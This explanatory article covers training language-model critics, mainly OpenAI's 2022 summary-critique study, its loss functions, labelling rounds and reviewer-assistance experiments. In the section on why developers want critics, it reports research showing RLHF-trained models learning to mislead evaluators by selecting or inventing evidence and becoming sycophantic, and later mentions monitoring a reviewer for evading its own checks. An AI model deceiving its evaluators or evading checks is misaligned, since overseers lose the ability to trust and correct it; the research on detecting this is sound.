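# Training language models to write critiques of summaries, stories and encyclopedia articles

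## What a critique model is and what it is for

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a text and writes a description of what is wrong with it. The text may be a summary, a short story, an encyclopedia article, a computer program or an answer to a question. Developers usually start from a general-purpose language model and train it further on flawed texts paired with critiques of them. A critic can help a writer revise, but much of the research aims to help the people whom AI companies rely on to judge their systems' output. These people overlook errors that a critic can point out.

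### The task

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 study from the AI company OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues set up the critique task in a way that several later projects adopted. The critic receives a question and an answer written by a person or a model, and returns a critique of the answer. Answering the question is called the base task. In the OpenAI study, the base task was mostly topic-based summarisation, in which the question is a passage plus a request to summarise one aspect of it, and the answer is the summary.

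In one example, a story follows a quiet king who does all the work himself, and only the end reveals that he is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarise the setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

An error detector given the same flawed summary would output only whether the summary contains a flaw, a yes-or-no property that Saunders and colleagues call critiqueability. A reward model would output a single number that stands for how much people would like the text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A refinement model would output a new summary that mentions Minecraft, and the reader would have to compare the two versions to work out what changed and why. A critique names the problem, and it can be useful even when the critic could not have written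 a good summary itself.

Some formats fall in between, such as highlighting the faulty words. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates their limits. In its example, the source text reports that Philips sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and that the police investigated for a month and then let Philips carry on. The summary states that Amazon made record sales and that the police ordered Amazon to close. Highlighting the words about the police order leaves it unclear whether the order never happened or somebody else gave it. Breaking the summary into small facts and marking "the police ordered Amazon to cease operations" as false is also ambiguous, since the mistake could be the company, the authority or the action. A sentence can state that the police allowed the company to continue. However, sentences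 are harder to evaluate, because two correct descriptions of the same error may share hardly any words, and a person or another model has to decide whether they match.

A critique can be a false alarm, claiming a flaw that isn't there. Saunders and colleagues therefore use a separate yes-or-no label, helpfulness, to record whether a critique points out a real shortcoming.

### How imitation produces a critic

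Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers on an enormous body of text so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller collection of example inputs and outputs. Lambert explains that the loss function, which training tries to minimize, stays the same. Developers normally calculate it only on the output tokens.

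For a critic, each training example has a source x (which includes the question), an answer a, and a critique c made up of tokens c₁ to c_T. A person or a stronger model, called a teacher model, has written the critique. Training minimises the following sum, added up over all the examples:

Loss = − Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, a, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the example critique, given the source, the answer and the critique so far. The term −log p is zero if the model assigns the right token a probability of one, about 0.7 if it assigns one half, and about 4.6 if it assigns one in a hundred. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, write the same objective as maximising the expected value of log p(c | x, a). The two agree because the log-probability of a whole critique is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

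The source and the answer appear only as conditions, to the right of the bar, so training does not penalize the model for failing to predict them. This matters more than usual for a critic, because if training also penalized errors on the answer's tokens, it would teach the model to write flawed summaries.

Training with this formula makes the model more likely to write the words of the example critique, whether or not they are true. If the example contains a mistake, the model learns to imitate it, and if the example leaves out the worst flaw, the model gets no credit for finding that flaw. Saunders and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way is unlikely to produce critiques that none of their human labellers would have written. Some projects then add reinforcement learning, which scores critiques that the model itself has generated.

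### Why developers want critics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has become a standard way to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests, then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to score well with the reward model. If people misjudge outputs in the second step, their errors become part of the training target in the third.

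People often misjudge even short texts with the source in front of them. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four benchmarks in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a document. By the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so the labels should follow the worst sentence. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence separately, then tested whether the human labels more closely followed the judgement of the worst sentence or the average across sentences. The labels were closer to the average for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. This evidence is indirect, and it is weak on the second pair of benchmarks. But the researchers also inspected 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.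 Similarly, Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset listed as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors for them to check, and they found errors in 128 of the summaries.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave as the reason for building critics that models might learn to produce outputs that look good but contain errors people systematically fail to notice. During training, a model can learn to exploit errors that reviewers miss regularly, whereas errors they missed at random would mostly add noise.

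In 2022 that was mostly a theoretical concern. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. After RLHF, they approved the model's answers to the reading questions 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and its programs 14.3 points more often, although correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned, among other things, to select or invent evidence for a wrong answer. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the basic mechanism doesn't seem to depend on either condition. *How RLHF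 Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a related mathematical result, that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, grows when sycophantic responses are over-represented among those that earn high reward.

A critic points out possible flaws in a text, so the reviewer can check them instead of searching for them. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving good feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate. The approach assumes, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, that checking a critique is easier than judging the answer unaided. This is plausible for computer programs, since confirming a reported bug usually takes less effort than finding it. But it is much less plausible for their own counterexample, a plan to deal with climate change, because a single objection may raise economic questions as hard as the original question.

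A bad critique may also be worse than none. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises the answers of a stronger one, which then revises them. Helpful critiques improved the results, but misleading ones could make them worse than what the stronger model achieved without a critique. The reader in that study was a model, but a human reviewer who can't tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one runs the same risk.

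### Summaries, stories and articles

OpenAI described its critics as working on summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts from the internet. The critics criticised only the summaries and took the source texts as given. In the Minecraft example, the critique concerns what the summary left out, not the quality of the story. Other researchers look for flaws in stories and encyclopedia articles themselves. That is a different task, mainly because the evidence for a critique has to come from somewhere other than a given source text.

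A model that critiques a summary has the source text in its input and can use it as evidence. Saunders and colleagues count leaving out something relevant as a flaw, while Peisakhovsky and colleagues ask only whether the source supports what the summary states (the models they tested kept reporting omissions despite instructions not to). Both judge a summary against its source rather than by whether it is true. If a summary adds a correct fact that the source never mentions, Peisakhovsky and colleagues count it as an error. Their models had trouble noticing such errors because the added fact agreed with what the models had learned in training.

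A story can't be checked against a source, but it can contradict itself. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines a continuity error as a proposition in the story that must be false if everything else that holds in the story's world is true. A simple example is a character who has never learned to swim but swims across a lake in the last scene. Because stories leave most things unsaid, the paper then loosens the definition to include the reader's own beliefs about how the world works. Judging consistency therefore depends partly on the reader, and judging whether an ending feels rushed or a character is dull depends on the reader far more. Saunders and colleagues doubted that critiques make sense as a training signal for such subjective matters, because when people's preferences differ, every text may be open to criticism. They also thought critics might be useful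 here, since readers could pick out the objections that matter to them without having to come up with all of them.

An encyclopedia article can be internally consistent and still wrong. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Wikipedia table that dates the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault 23 years too early. A reader can notice the mistake only by comparing the table with another article, which says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title in 1515. Using a system that searches the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting statements, the researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English edition contradict another fact there. A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements is wrong, but an editor has to consult the original sources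 to find out which one to correct.

In the formula above, the evidence for a critique of a summary is in x. For a story, it is mostly in a, the story itself, and in what the model has learned about people and the world. For an article, it may be in neither x nor a unless someone retrieves it and adds it to the input. This matters for training because an example critique that corrects a date from a book the model cannot consult may teach the model to correct dates confidently, whether or not it has grounds for doing so.

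### Flaws, precision, recall and transfer

The wrong date in the Châtellerault table is a natural flaw, one that somebody made without being asked to. A planted flaw is one that a person, a rule or a model puts into a text on purpose. Akyürek and colleagues plant very simple flaws. A program takes the correctly sorted list "book, greek, house, mug", deletes the last word, and records the critique "The word mug is missing." Planting produces both the flaw and a correct critique with almost no work, but planted flaws can differ from natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), bugs that contractors inserted into computer code were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than bugs that reviewers had caught in a model's ordinary output. A good score on planted flaws is therefore uncertain evidence that a critique model will do well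 on natural ones.

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits each critique into its smallest self-contained points to measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the critic's points that are factually correct. Recall is the share of the points in a reference critique, ideally a complete one, that the critic covers. The summary about Philips and Amazon contains three errors: the record, the company and the order to close. Suppose a critic correctly objects to the company and the order, and wrongly objects to the length of the investigation and the mention of the police. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall 2/3. The F1 score, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is about 0.57.

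*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calculates precision differently, by counting how many of the critic's points match critiques that people have written. A critic therefore loses precision when it finds a real error that those people overlooked. Such oversights are not rare. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues searched their own data for errors that earlier annotators had missed, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

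Transfer is how well a critic works on errors, texts or authors that were absent from its training data. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. They then ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, people who checked the answer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second reviewer looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but some of the skill evidently carried over to tasks other than code. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) found that critiques from a teacher model were useful training data across different programming languages and coding agents. Neither study tested transfer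 from summaries to stories or articles, where the evidence for a critique changes along with the text.

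## How OpenAI's summary critic was trained

OpenAI paid contractors by the hour to produce the training examples for its 2022 critic. These labellers wrote summaries, criticised and corrected a model's summaries, and judged whether the model's critiques were good. Saunders and colleagues then trained a single language model to do all these tasks.

### Passages and questions

The source texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. Most tasks used texts of fewer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. The researchers also gathered tasks on texts of up to 4,096 tokens but did not train on them. They used longer passages in their experiments with human reviewers, and noticed no drop in the quality of the critiques on the longer texts.

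Labellers read a passage, wrote one to eight questions about it, and answered each with a summary. OpenAI collected over 6,000 questions and summaries this way, on over 2,000 passages. Most answers were meant to be two to ten sentences long. Answering a question had to take more than searching the passage for a keyword, and had to require significant information that an ordinary one-paragraph summary of the whole passage would leave out. Without these conditions, a model could have done well by copying a sentence or giving the same general summary every time.

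Labellers were also supposed to include at least one topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the right response was "No answer". The model learned to give this response, but sometimes gave it when the passage did cover the topic. For example, when asked about the reliability of earthquake predictions, it returned "No answer", although the article discussed decades of failed predictions. Labellers could then criticise natural flaws like this one.

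### Why the data came in rounds

Most of the tasks needed model-written text as input, so the researchers alternated between collecting data and training a model on everything they had collected so far.

The first round produced only questions and summaries. A model trained on these then wrote topic-based summaries, which labellers criticised and refined in the next round. The labellers' own summaries would have been less suitable for this, because people and models make different mistakes and the aim was to help people evaluate models.

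Adding the critiques and refinements to the training data produced a model that could write critiques. In the last round, labellers saw between 8 and 16 of its critiques for each answer and marked which were helpful. This round had to wait until there were model-written critiques to judge. Human-written critiques would have been a poor substitute because labellers try to write helpful ones, so nearly every label would presumably have been "Yes", and a model would have learned little about what a bad critique looks like.

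Labellers could also add their own critiques in this last round. They had to decide whether a helpful critique existed if none of the model's were helpful, or whether they could offer a substantively different and better one if some were.

The procedure was expensive, and Saunders and colleagues say others may find it hard to replicate, partly because it needs large models, a lot of human data and repeated rounds.

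### What counted as a critique

In the critique round, a labeller saw a passage, several questions and several model-written answers to each question. The labeller rated every answer from 1 to 7, ranked the answers, and then wrote critiques of each one, starting with the most important. Labellers had to write at least one critique for any answer rated below 7.

Each critique had to be specific, so the instructions ruled out remarks such as "This answer could be better", which is true of almost any summary and doesn't identify anything to fix. Each critique also had to be fairly atomic, meaning that it should not combine unrelated flaws. This makes the later yes-or-no judgement of helpfulness much clearer, since a critique with one correct point and one false one would have no obvious label.

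The labeller rated the severity of each critique as minor, medium, major or critical. Each level was supposed to be about twice as severe as the one below. For topic-based summaries, the labeller also chose a category: "coverage" if the summary left out relevant information from the passage; "accuracy" if it gave incorrect information; "coherence" if it was badly written, confusing or nonsensical; and "other" for everything else. For example, the critique that the Minecraft summary failed to mention the video game would be a coverage critique.

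In one version of the task, labellers also highlighted the evidence for a critique. They had to highlight text in the summary for accuracy and coherence critiques, and in the passage for coverage critiques, because they couldn't highlight information in the summary that was missing from it.

The critiques that the model was trained to write did not include a flaw's severity or category. It therefore learned to state flaws but not to grade them, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that its judgements of helpfulness might favour nitpicks over severe flaws. Their suspicion is easy to understand from one of their random samples, in which the model proposed changing "principals" to "principles" in a summary of a speech on human rights. The labeller accepted this as helpful, and it is helpful as a spelling correction, but it has nothing to do with whether the summary represents the speech fairly.

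When labellers also wrote refinements, they wrote one for each critique, and each refinement improved on the one before. An answer with three critiques therefore had three successive rewrites. The researchers assumed that only the last rewrite was free of flaws, which gave them four critiqueability labels (yes, yes, yes, no) without asking anyone a separate question. This partly explains why they had about twice as many of these labels as critiques.

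It also means that "No" records only that the labeller found no flaws; the summary may still have some. If a labeller overlooks an error, the model is trained to treat the summary as fine. OpenAI did check its labellers to some extent, by looking at how often other labellers criticised a person's summaries and by giving about 5% of tasks to ten people to see whether their rankings agreed. Labellers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques, no more often than when comparing two answers. There is therefore little sign that critiques were easier to judge than summaries for this task.

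### Deliberately misleading summaries

OpenAI also asked labellers to write misleading summaries, which had to be clearly wrong but take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. The flaw had to be severe. The summary could contradict something in the passage that was hard to find or only implied, or it could omit an important detail that readers would easily overlook. The labeller then wrote a critique of the summary. One critique was usually enough, because the summary was not supposed to have other flaws that were easy to criticise.

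Because the flaws in the misleading summaries were planted, the labeller who wrote each summary knows the right critique in advance. Researchers can ask that labeller whether a reviewer found the intended flaw. When a reviewer accepts a critique of an ordinary summary, researchers can't easily tell whether the flaw is real. For the experiments with reviewers, the same labeller also wrote an honest answer to the same question. With both answers, the researchers could test whether a model picked out the honest one, without depending on a reviewer to notice what was wrong with the other.

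Some of the misleading summaries are very well made. One honest summary describes the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury and ends with the fact that it has almost 50 responsibilities. The misleading version omits only this last sentence, so it seems to list all the duties when it covers only a minority of them. In another pair, about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, the labeller replaced "police service" with "judges".

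Other misleading answers are crude. The paper prints ten cases drawn at random from those in which reviewers had used the model's critiques. In two, the misleading answer is "No answer" to a question that the passage does answer. In another, it is the claim that a character is "ambitious and greedy". The instructions were hard to satisfy because more severe flaws are usually easier to see. The labeller who put judges into the Azerbaijan summary wrote a subtle flaw, but rated it as only minor.

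McAleese and colleagues later also asked contractors to insert an error and describe it, and used the results for most of CriticGPT's training data.

### The mix of tasks

The table gives the number of training examples for each main task. "Question" here includes the passage. The last column covers question-answering and general summarisation, which labellers worked on early in the project. The researchers later switched to topic-based summaries but kept the older data in the training set.

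| Task | Input | Output | Topic-based summaries | Older tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | Answer | 6,235 | 43,285 |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no | 31,279 | 55,042 |
| Critique | Question, answer | Critique | 15,277 | 19,194 |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no | 41,724 | 0 |
| Refinement | Question, answer, usually a critique | New answer | 14,323 | 19,194 |

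Helpfulness is the largest task for topic-based summaries because a labeller could judge up to 16 critiques of one answer, and judging a critique takes much less work than writing one. The researchers trained the model to refine answers both with a critique (conditional refinement) and without one (direct refinement) by removing the critique from the input half the time. People wrote all the critiques in the conditional examples, although the model would later have to refine its answers using its own critiques.

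The older tasks account for 56% of the critiques in the table, so the "summary critic" learned mostly from other material, some of it ordinary question-answering. Saunders and colleagues report their main results only for topic-based summaries. They did not test a critic trained without the older data, so it is unclear how much that data contributed.

The researchers also trained the model on auxiliary tasks, such as writing questions about a passage and finding quotations that support an answer or a critique. For a while they had it write a whole list of critiques at once, which might have reduced repetition, but they switched to one critique at a time to keep the setup simple. Labellers often wrote several critiques of a summary, so the same summary could appear in several training examples, each with a different critique as its target. Training on such examples teaches a model to divide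 its probability among the possible critiques, so the researchers could get different ones by sampling repeatedly.

Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained one model on all the tasks so that the critic would be as capable as the summariser. They also expected the critic to share whatever the summariser "knows about" its own mistakes. The drawback is that if the model misinterprets a passage when summarising it, it is likely to misinterpret it in the same way when critiquing the summary.

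In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues instead trained a small, separate critic and left the summariser, GPT-3, untouched, although it was more than 200 times as large. This cost less than training GPT-3, and it works even when the summariser belongs to a company that does not let outsiders train it. OpenAI has continued to use the same model as both writer and critic. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that uses the same underlying model as the code generator but can also look through the whole codebase and run programs. They monitor whether the model learns to evade its own checks, and had seen no clear sign of this by the end of 2025.

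### From labels to training text

A language model takes each task as a single string of text. Saunders and colleagues put the parts of every example in the same order, leaving out any it didn't need: passage, question, answer, critiqueability, critique, helpfulness, refinement. They briefly tried other orders on a reading-comprehension task and found that the order made little difference.

A critique example begins with the passage, the question and the answer, followed by the fixed prompt "Are there any critiques for the above answer? If so, write one". It ends with "Yes" and the critique, or with "No" if the labeller found no flaw.

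The researchers computed the loss only on the tokens that a person had supplied as the demonstration for the task, and masked the rest. The model still reads the masked tokens. In a critique example, these are the passage, the question and the answer, so the model does not practice writing flawed summaries.

The fixed order let the researchers merge the critiqueability label "Yes" and the critique into one example. The loss for that example is the earlier formula with a term added for "Yes":

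Loss = − log p(Yes | x, a) − Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, a, Yes, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

For an answer without a critique, the loss is − log p(No | x, a). The model learns to detect flaws from the first term and to describe them from the sum.

In the merged format, every critique in the training data follows a "Yes", so the data has no examples of what to write after a "Yes" when the answer is flawless. If someone inserts the "Yes" by hand, the model will write a critique even if there is nothing to criticise. Saunders and colleagues did this deliberately to get a critique of every answer, and used separate scores to decide which critiques were worth having.

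The researchers shuffled the examples and trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data. They adjusted only the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model's internal numbers, and kept the other settings close to those of pretraining. Training for a single epoch limits how much a model memorises, but less so here than usual, because the same passages recur across examples. The topic-based tasks, including the auxiliary ones, have more than 130,000 examples drawn from about two thousand passages, so each passage appeared dozens of times. The test set used separate passages. The researchers trained five models of different capability on the same data, which let them study the effect of scale.

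OpenAI trained this critic entirely by imitation, which later work often uses only as a first stage. *DeepCritic* (2025), which trains a model to criticise step-by-step mathematical solutions, uses about 4,500 critiques to teach the model the format and then switches to reinforcement learning. Like the 2022 critic, CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, but McAleese and colleagues trained it with RLHF, using people's ratings of its critiques.

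### The Minecraft story, task by task

The story about King Steve shows what each task contributes to the loss. Saunders and colleagues' largest model wrote the published critique and refinement for this test-set passage, but they have the same form as the labellers' demonstrations, so we can treat them as training examples.

For the base task, the input is the story and the request to summarise its setting. The target would be a summary written by a labeller, ideally one that mentions the video game, and the loss covers every token of it. The summary about a medieval kingdom can't be the target because a model wrote it.

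In the critique example, the input consists of the story, the request, that flawed summary and the fixed prompt. The loss covers "Yes" and the sentence "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." To predict the words "video game", the model has to connect the summary with the mention of Minecraft at the end of the story. A model that has only learned how critiques usually begin can predict "The answer should mention" quite well but has little basis for predicting the rest.

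For helpfulness, the critique is also part of the input, and the critiqueability label is omitted. The target is the single word "Yes", so the loss rewards the model only for recognising a good critique, not for writing one.

In conditional refinement, the model reads the same summary and critique and must write the improved summary, which places the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft". The loss covers all 50 words of the new summary, but only five of them, "in the video game Minecraft", add information. The rest repeats the old summary almost word for word, which is easy to predict once the model has learned to copy. Much of what the model can learn from this example about fixing the flaw therefore comes from those few words.

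Direct refinement skips the critique. The model is told only that the summary contains a flaw, and has to work out what to change. In this case OpenAI's largest model managed it, though not elegantly, by keeping the old summary and adding at the end that the setting is in a video game.

### Turning yes or no into a score

If a model writes "Yes" when asked whether a critique is helpful, it might be almost certain or it might be close to undecided. To keep this information, Saunders and colleagues did not have the model write the word at all. They read off the probabilities of the two possible words and calculated:

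Score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This gives a critiqueability score at the critiqueability position and a helpfulness score at the helpfulness position. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Dividing by the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities excludes the other tokens, which are not valid answers.

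The probabilities come from logits, the raw numbers that a language model calculates for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logit z of a token into a probability, the model takes exp(z) and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. *OSCAR* (2026), which uses this kind of score to check the results of an image search, writes out the next step. The large sum appears in both P(Yes) and P(No), so it cancels:

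Score = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_No − z_Yes))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 if they are equal and about 0.88 if the logit for "Yes" is higher by 2.

The training loss makes a well-trained model's score an estimate of how likely a labeller is to call a critique helpful. Suppose three out of four labellers would call a certain kind of critique helpful. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of s and "No" the rest, its average loss on such critiques is − 0.75 log s − 0.25 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.75. The score does not measure how serious the flaw is, or whether the labeller would be right.

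The labels behind such scores can be rough, as one of the random samples shows. The story describes a world with an eighth day of the week, and the summary contains only that fact. Three of the model's critiques make only the point that the summary should mention the Transitioners, who appear in the story. Their helpfulness scores are 0.709, 0.722 and 0.744, yet the labeller marked only the one that scored 0.722 as helpful. Perhaps the labeller found the other two redundant. But each critique is a separate training example, and a model given one critique at a time can't learn that it repeats another.

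Researchers can use the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it. They can also generate several critiques and choose the one with the highest helpfulness score. The critique about the video game was chosen this way from eight. Another critique of the same summary, drawn at random, reads "The story is set in a kingdom in Minecraft." This gives the right answer but leaves the reader to work out that the summary lacks it.

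The same calculation is still used for other yes-or-no judgements. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026), a study of document search, first asked a small model to write out a relevance rating, for example from 0 to 10. The ratings were unstable, and ranking documents by them gave worse results than the original search. Ranking by scores calculated from the logits of "Yes" and "No" gave better results than either. However, the researchers also switched to models built for ranking documents, so some of the improvement may have come from the new models.

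### The released data

OpenAI published the data it used to train the final models, with separate training and test files for the base task, the critiques and the helpfulness judgements. It also released records of its experiments with reviewers, including the misleading summaries and the critiques that the summaries' writers had intended.

This made it possible to train a summary critic without hiring labellers. Akyürek and colleagues took 14,230 examples for training, 1,150 for validation and 2,658 for testing, each with a passage and question, a model's summary and a critique. They did not train their critic on separate labels for critiqueability or helpfulness, so it had to handle both implicitly.

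## What its critiques did for human reviewers

In the main experiment of OpenAI's 2022 study, people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they could see the model's critiques of it, although many of the extra flaws were small.

### The assistance experiment

For each question, Saunders and colleagues used three summaries: one by their best model, an honest one by a labeller, and a misleading one by the same labeller with a hidden flaw. Two reviewers critiqued each summary, one alone and one with the model's help, so each question had six conditions and six reviewers. None of the reviewers had seen the passage before. The researchers chose longer passages than those in the training data because they wanted a task on which help would make a larger difference.

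The reviewers wrote as many different critiques as they could and rated the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

Assisted reviewers also saw up to eight critiques by the model. The researchers sampled these at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, and at higher values the critiques vary more. The researchers removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness score and displayed the scores. Reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

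Reviewers wrote more critiques of all three kinds of summary when they had the model's help. On model-written summaries, assisted reviewers found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted reviewers, and gave an average rating of 4.9, compared with 5.6.

Most of the assisted reviewers' critiques came from the model. Assisted reviewers copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted reviewers wrote in total, and probably wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted reviewers did. The model therefore partly replaced their own search for flaws. This isn't necessarily a problem, since the model may have pointed out flaws they would have found anyway.

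Reviewers took about a minute longer for each additional critique they found, but help did not otherwise noticeably change their speed. In an earlier trial, unassisted reviewers spent 6.3 minutes on a summary and found 0.74 critiques on average. With four model critiques they spent 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they spent 6.3 minutes and found 1.31.

Critiques most increased the number of minor flaws and coverage flaws that reviewers found. Reviewers also found more major, critical and accuracy flaws, but those increases were smaller. Coverage critiques are easy to produce because a summary always leaves something out. One labeller had summarised what a text says about asynchronous programming in a single sentence. The unassisted reviewer gave the summary a 7, while the assisted reviewer copied a critique that the definition wasn't full enough and gave it a 5. Which score was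 right depends on how detailed the summary was supposed to be.

In another published sample, the critic helped with one summary of a story but added little on a second. The story is about a man who finds his coworker Mike dead. A labeller's honest summary said the two men worked at a "court", and the unassisted reviewer gave it full marks. The critic corrected this to a golf course. For the model's own summary, the assisted reviewer copied only the remark that it "includes extraneous information not useful for the task", which would fit almost any summary. The unassisted reviewer noticed that the summary has the narrator walking to Mike's cart, when in the story the narrator runs.

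### Whether the extra critiques were valid

Saunders and colleagues checked whether reviewers found more flaws only because they accepted whatever the model wrote. They asked the writers of the misleading summaries whether each reviewer had found the intended flaw and whether the reviewer's other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the planted flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
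| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The margins are one standard error. The improvement in finding the planted flaw is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, and the increase in valid critiques is about three times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The increase in novel critiques is smaller than its standard error and may be noise.

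The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which is good evidence that reviewers had not become much less discriminating. But because they wrote more critiques, they also wrote more invalid ones. If the shares and counts in the table cover the same critiques, invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

This check did not cover the model-written summaries, so the drop in their ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 could reflect better judgement, excessive suspicion or both. Individual ratings were also erratic. In one misleading summary, soldiers take away a girl's mother, when in the story they take her father. The assisted reviewer copied the correct critique and marked the flaw as critical, but still rated the summary 7 out of 7.

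### How the critiques compared with people's

Saunders and colleagues also had labellers judge critiques directly, using summaries in which people had found flaws. They compared their critic with InstructGPT, a version of the same pretrained model trained to follow instructions in general but not trained on this task. The critic's critiques were helpful more often than InstructGPT's, whether InstructGPT received only an instruction or also some examples, but much less often than critiques by people. InstructGPT did surprisingly well, which suggests that some of the critic's skill came from general training rather than from the labellers' critiques.

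General-purpose models have since come to compare better with human reviewers, at least for scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a measure that combines correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so the humans may have scored lower because they included weaker objections.

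Kim and colleagues found that the AI reviewers were still too critical of minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) also reports complaints about nitpicking among 320 written comments on a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents also complained of factual errors and warned that the AI reviews could mislead the human reviewers.

### Larger models and their own mistakes

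A model may write a flawed summary even when it can identify the flaws, possibly because recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. To see how this depends on a model's capability, Saunders and colleagues had each of their five models criticise its own summaries.

Labellers found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. The flaws that remained were also harder to criticise. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which labellers had found a flaw. In these experiments, the models' ability to criticise improved faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise.

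Saunders and colleagues were cautious about this trend. Most critiques in their training data were of summaries written by fairly capable models, which may have favoured the larger critics, though they thought the effect was minimal. The results were also less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program could check every critique. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

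*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a later study, gives some reason for this caution. It found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger model from DeepSeek, and it proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to fix. But it measured whether a model could correct itself without outside help, not whether its critiques would help a person, so both results can be true.

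### Rewriting a summary with a critique

A critique can also help the model that wrote the summary. In the refinement experiments, a model criticised its own summary and then used the critique to rewrite it. Labellers compared the new version with the original. Since some summaries had nothing to fix, the model could keep the original if its critiqueability score suggested that the new version was no better.

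Refinement clearly improved the larger models' summaries. It had little or no effect on the smaller models' summaries, and when the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, small models followed critiques very badly.

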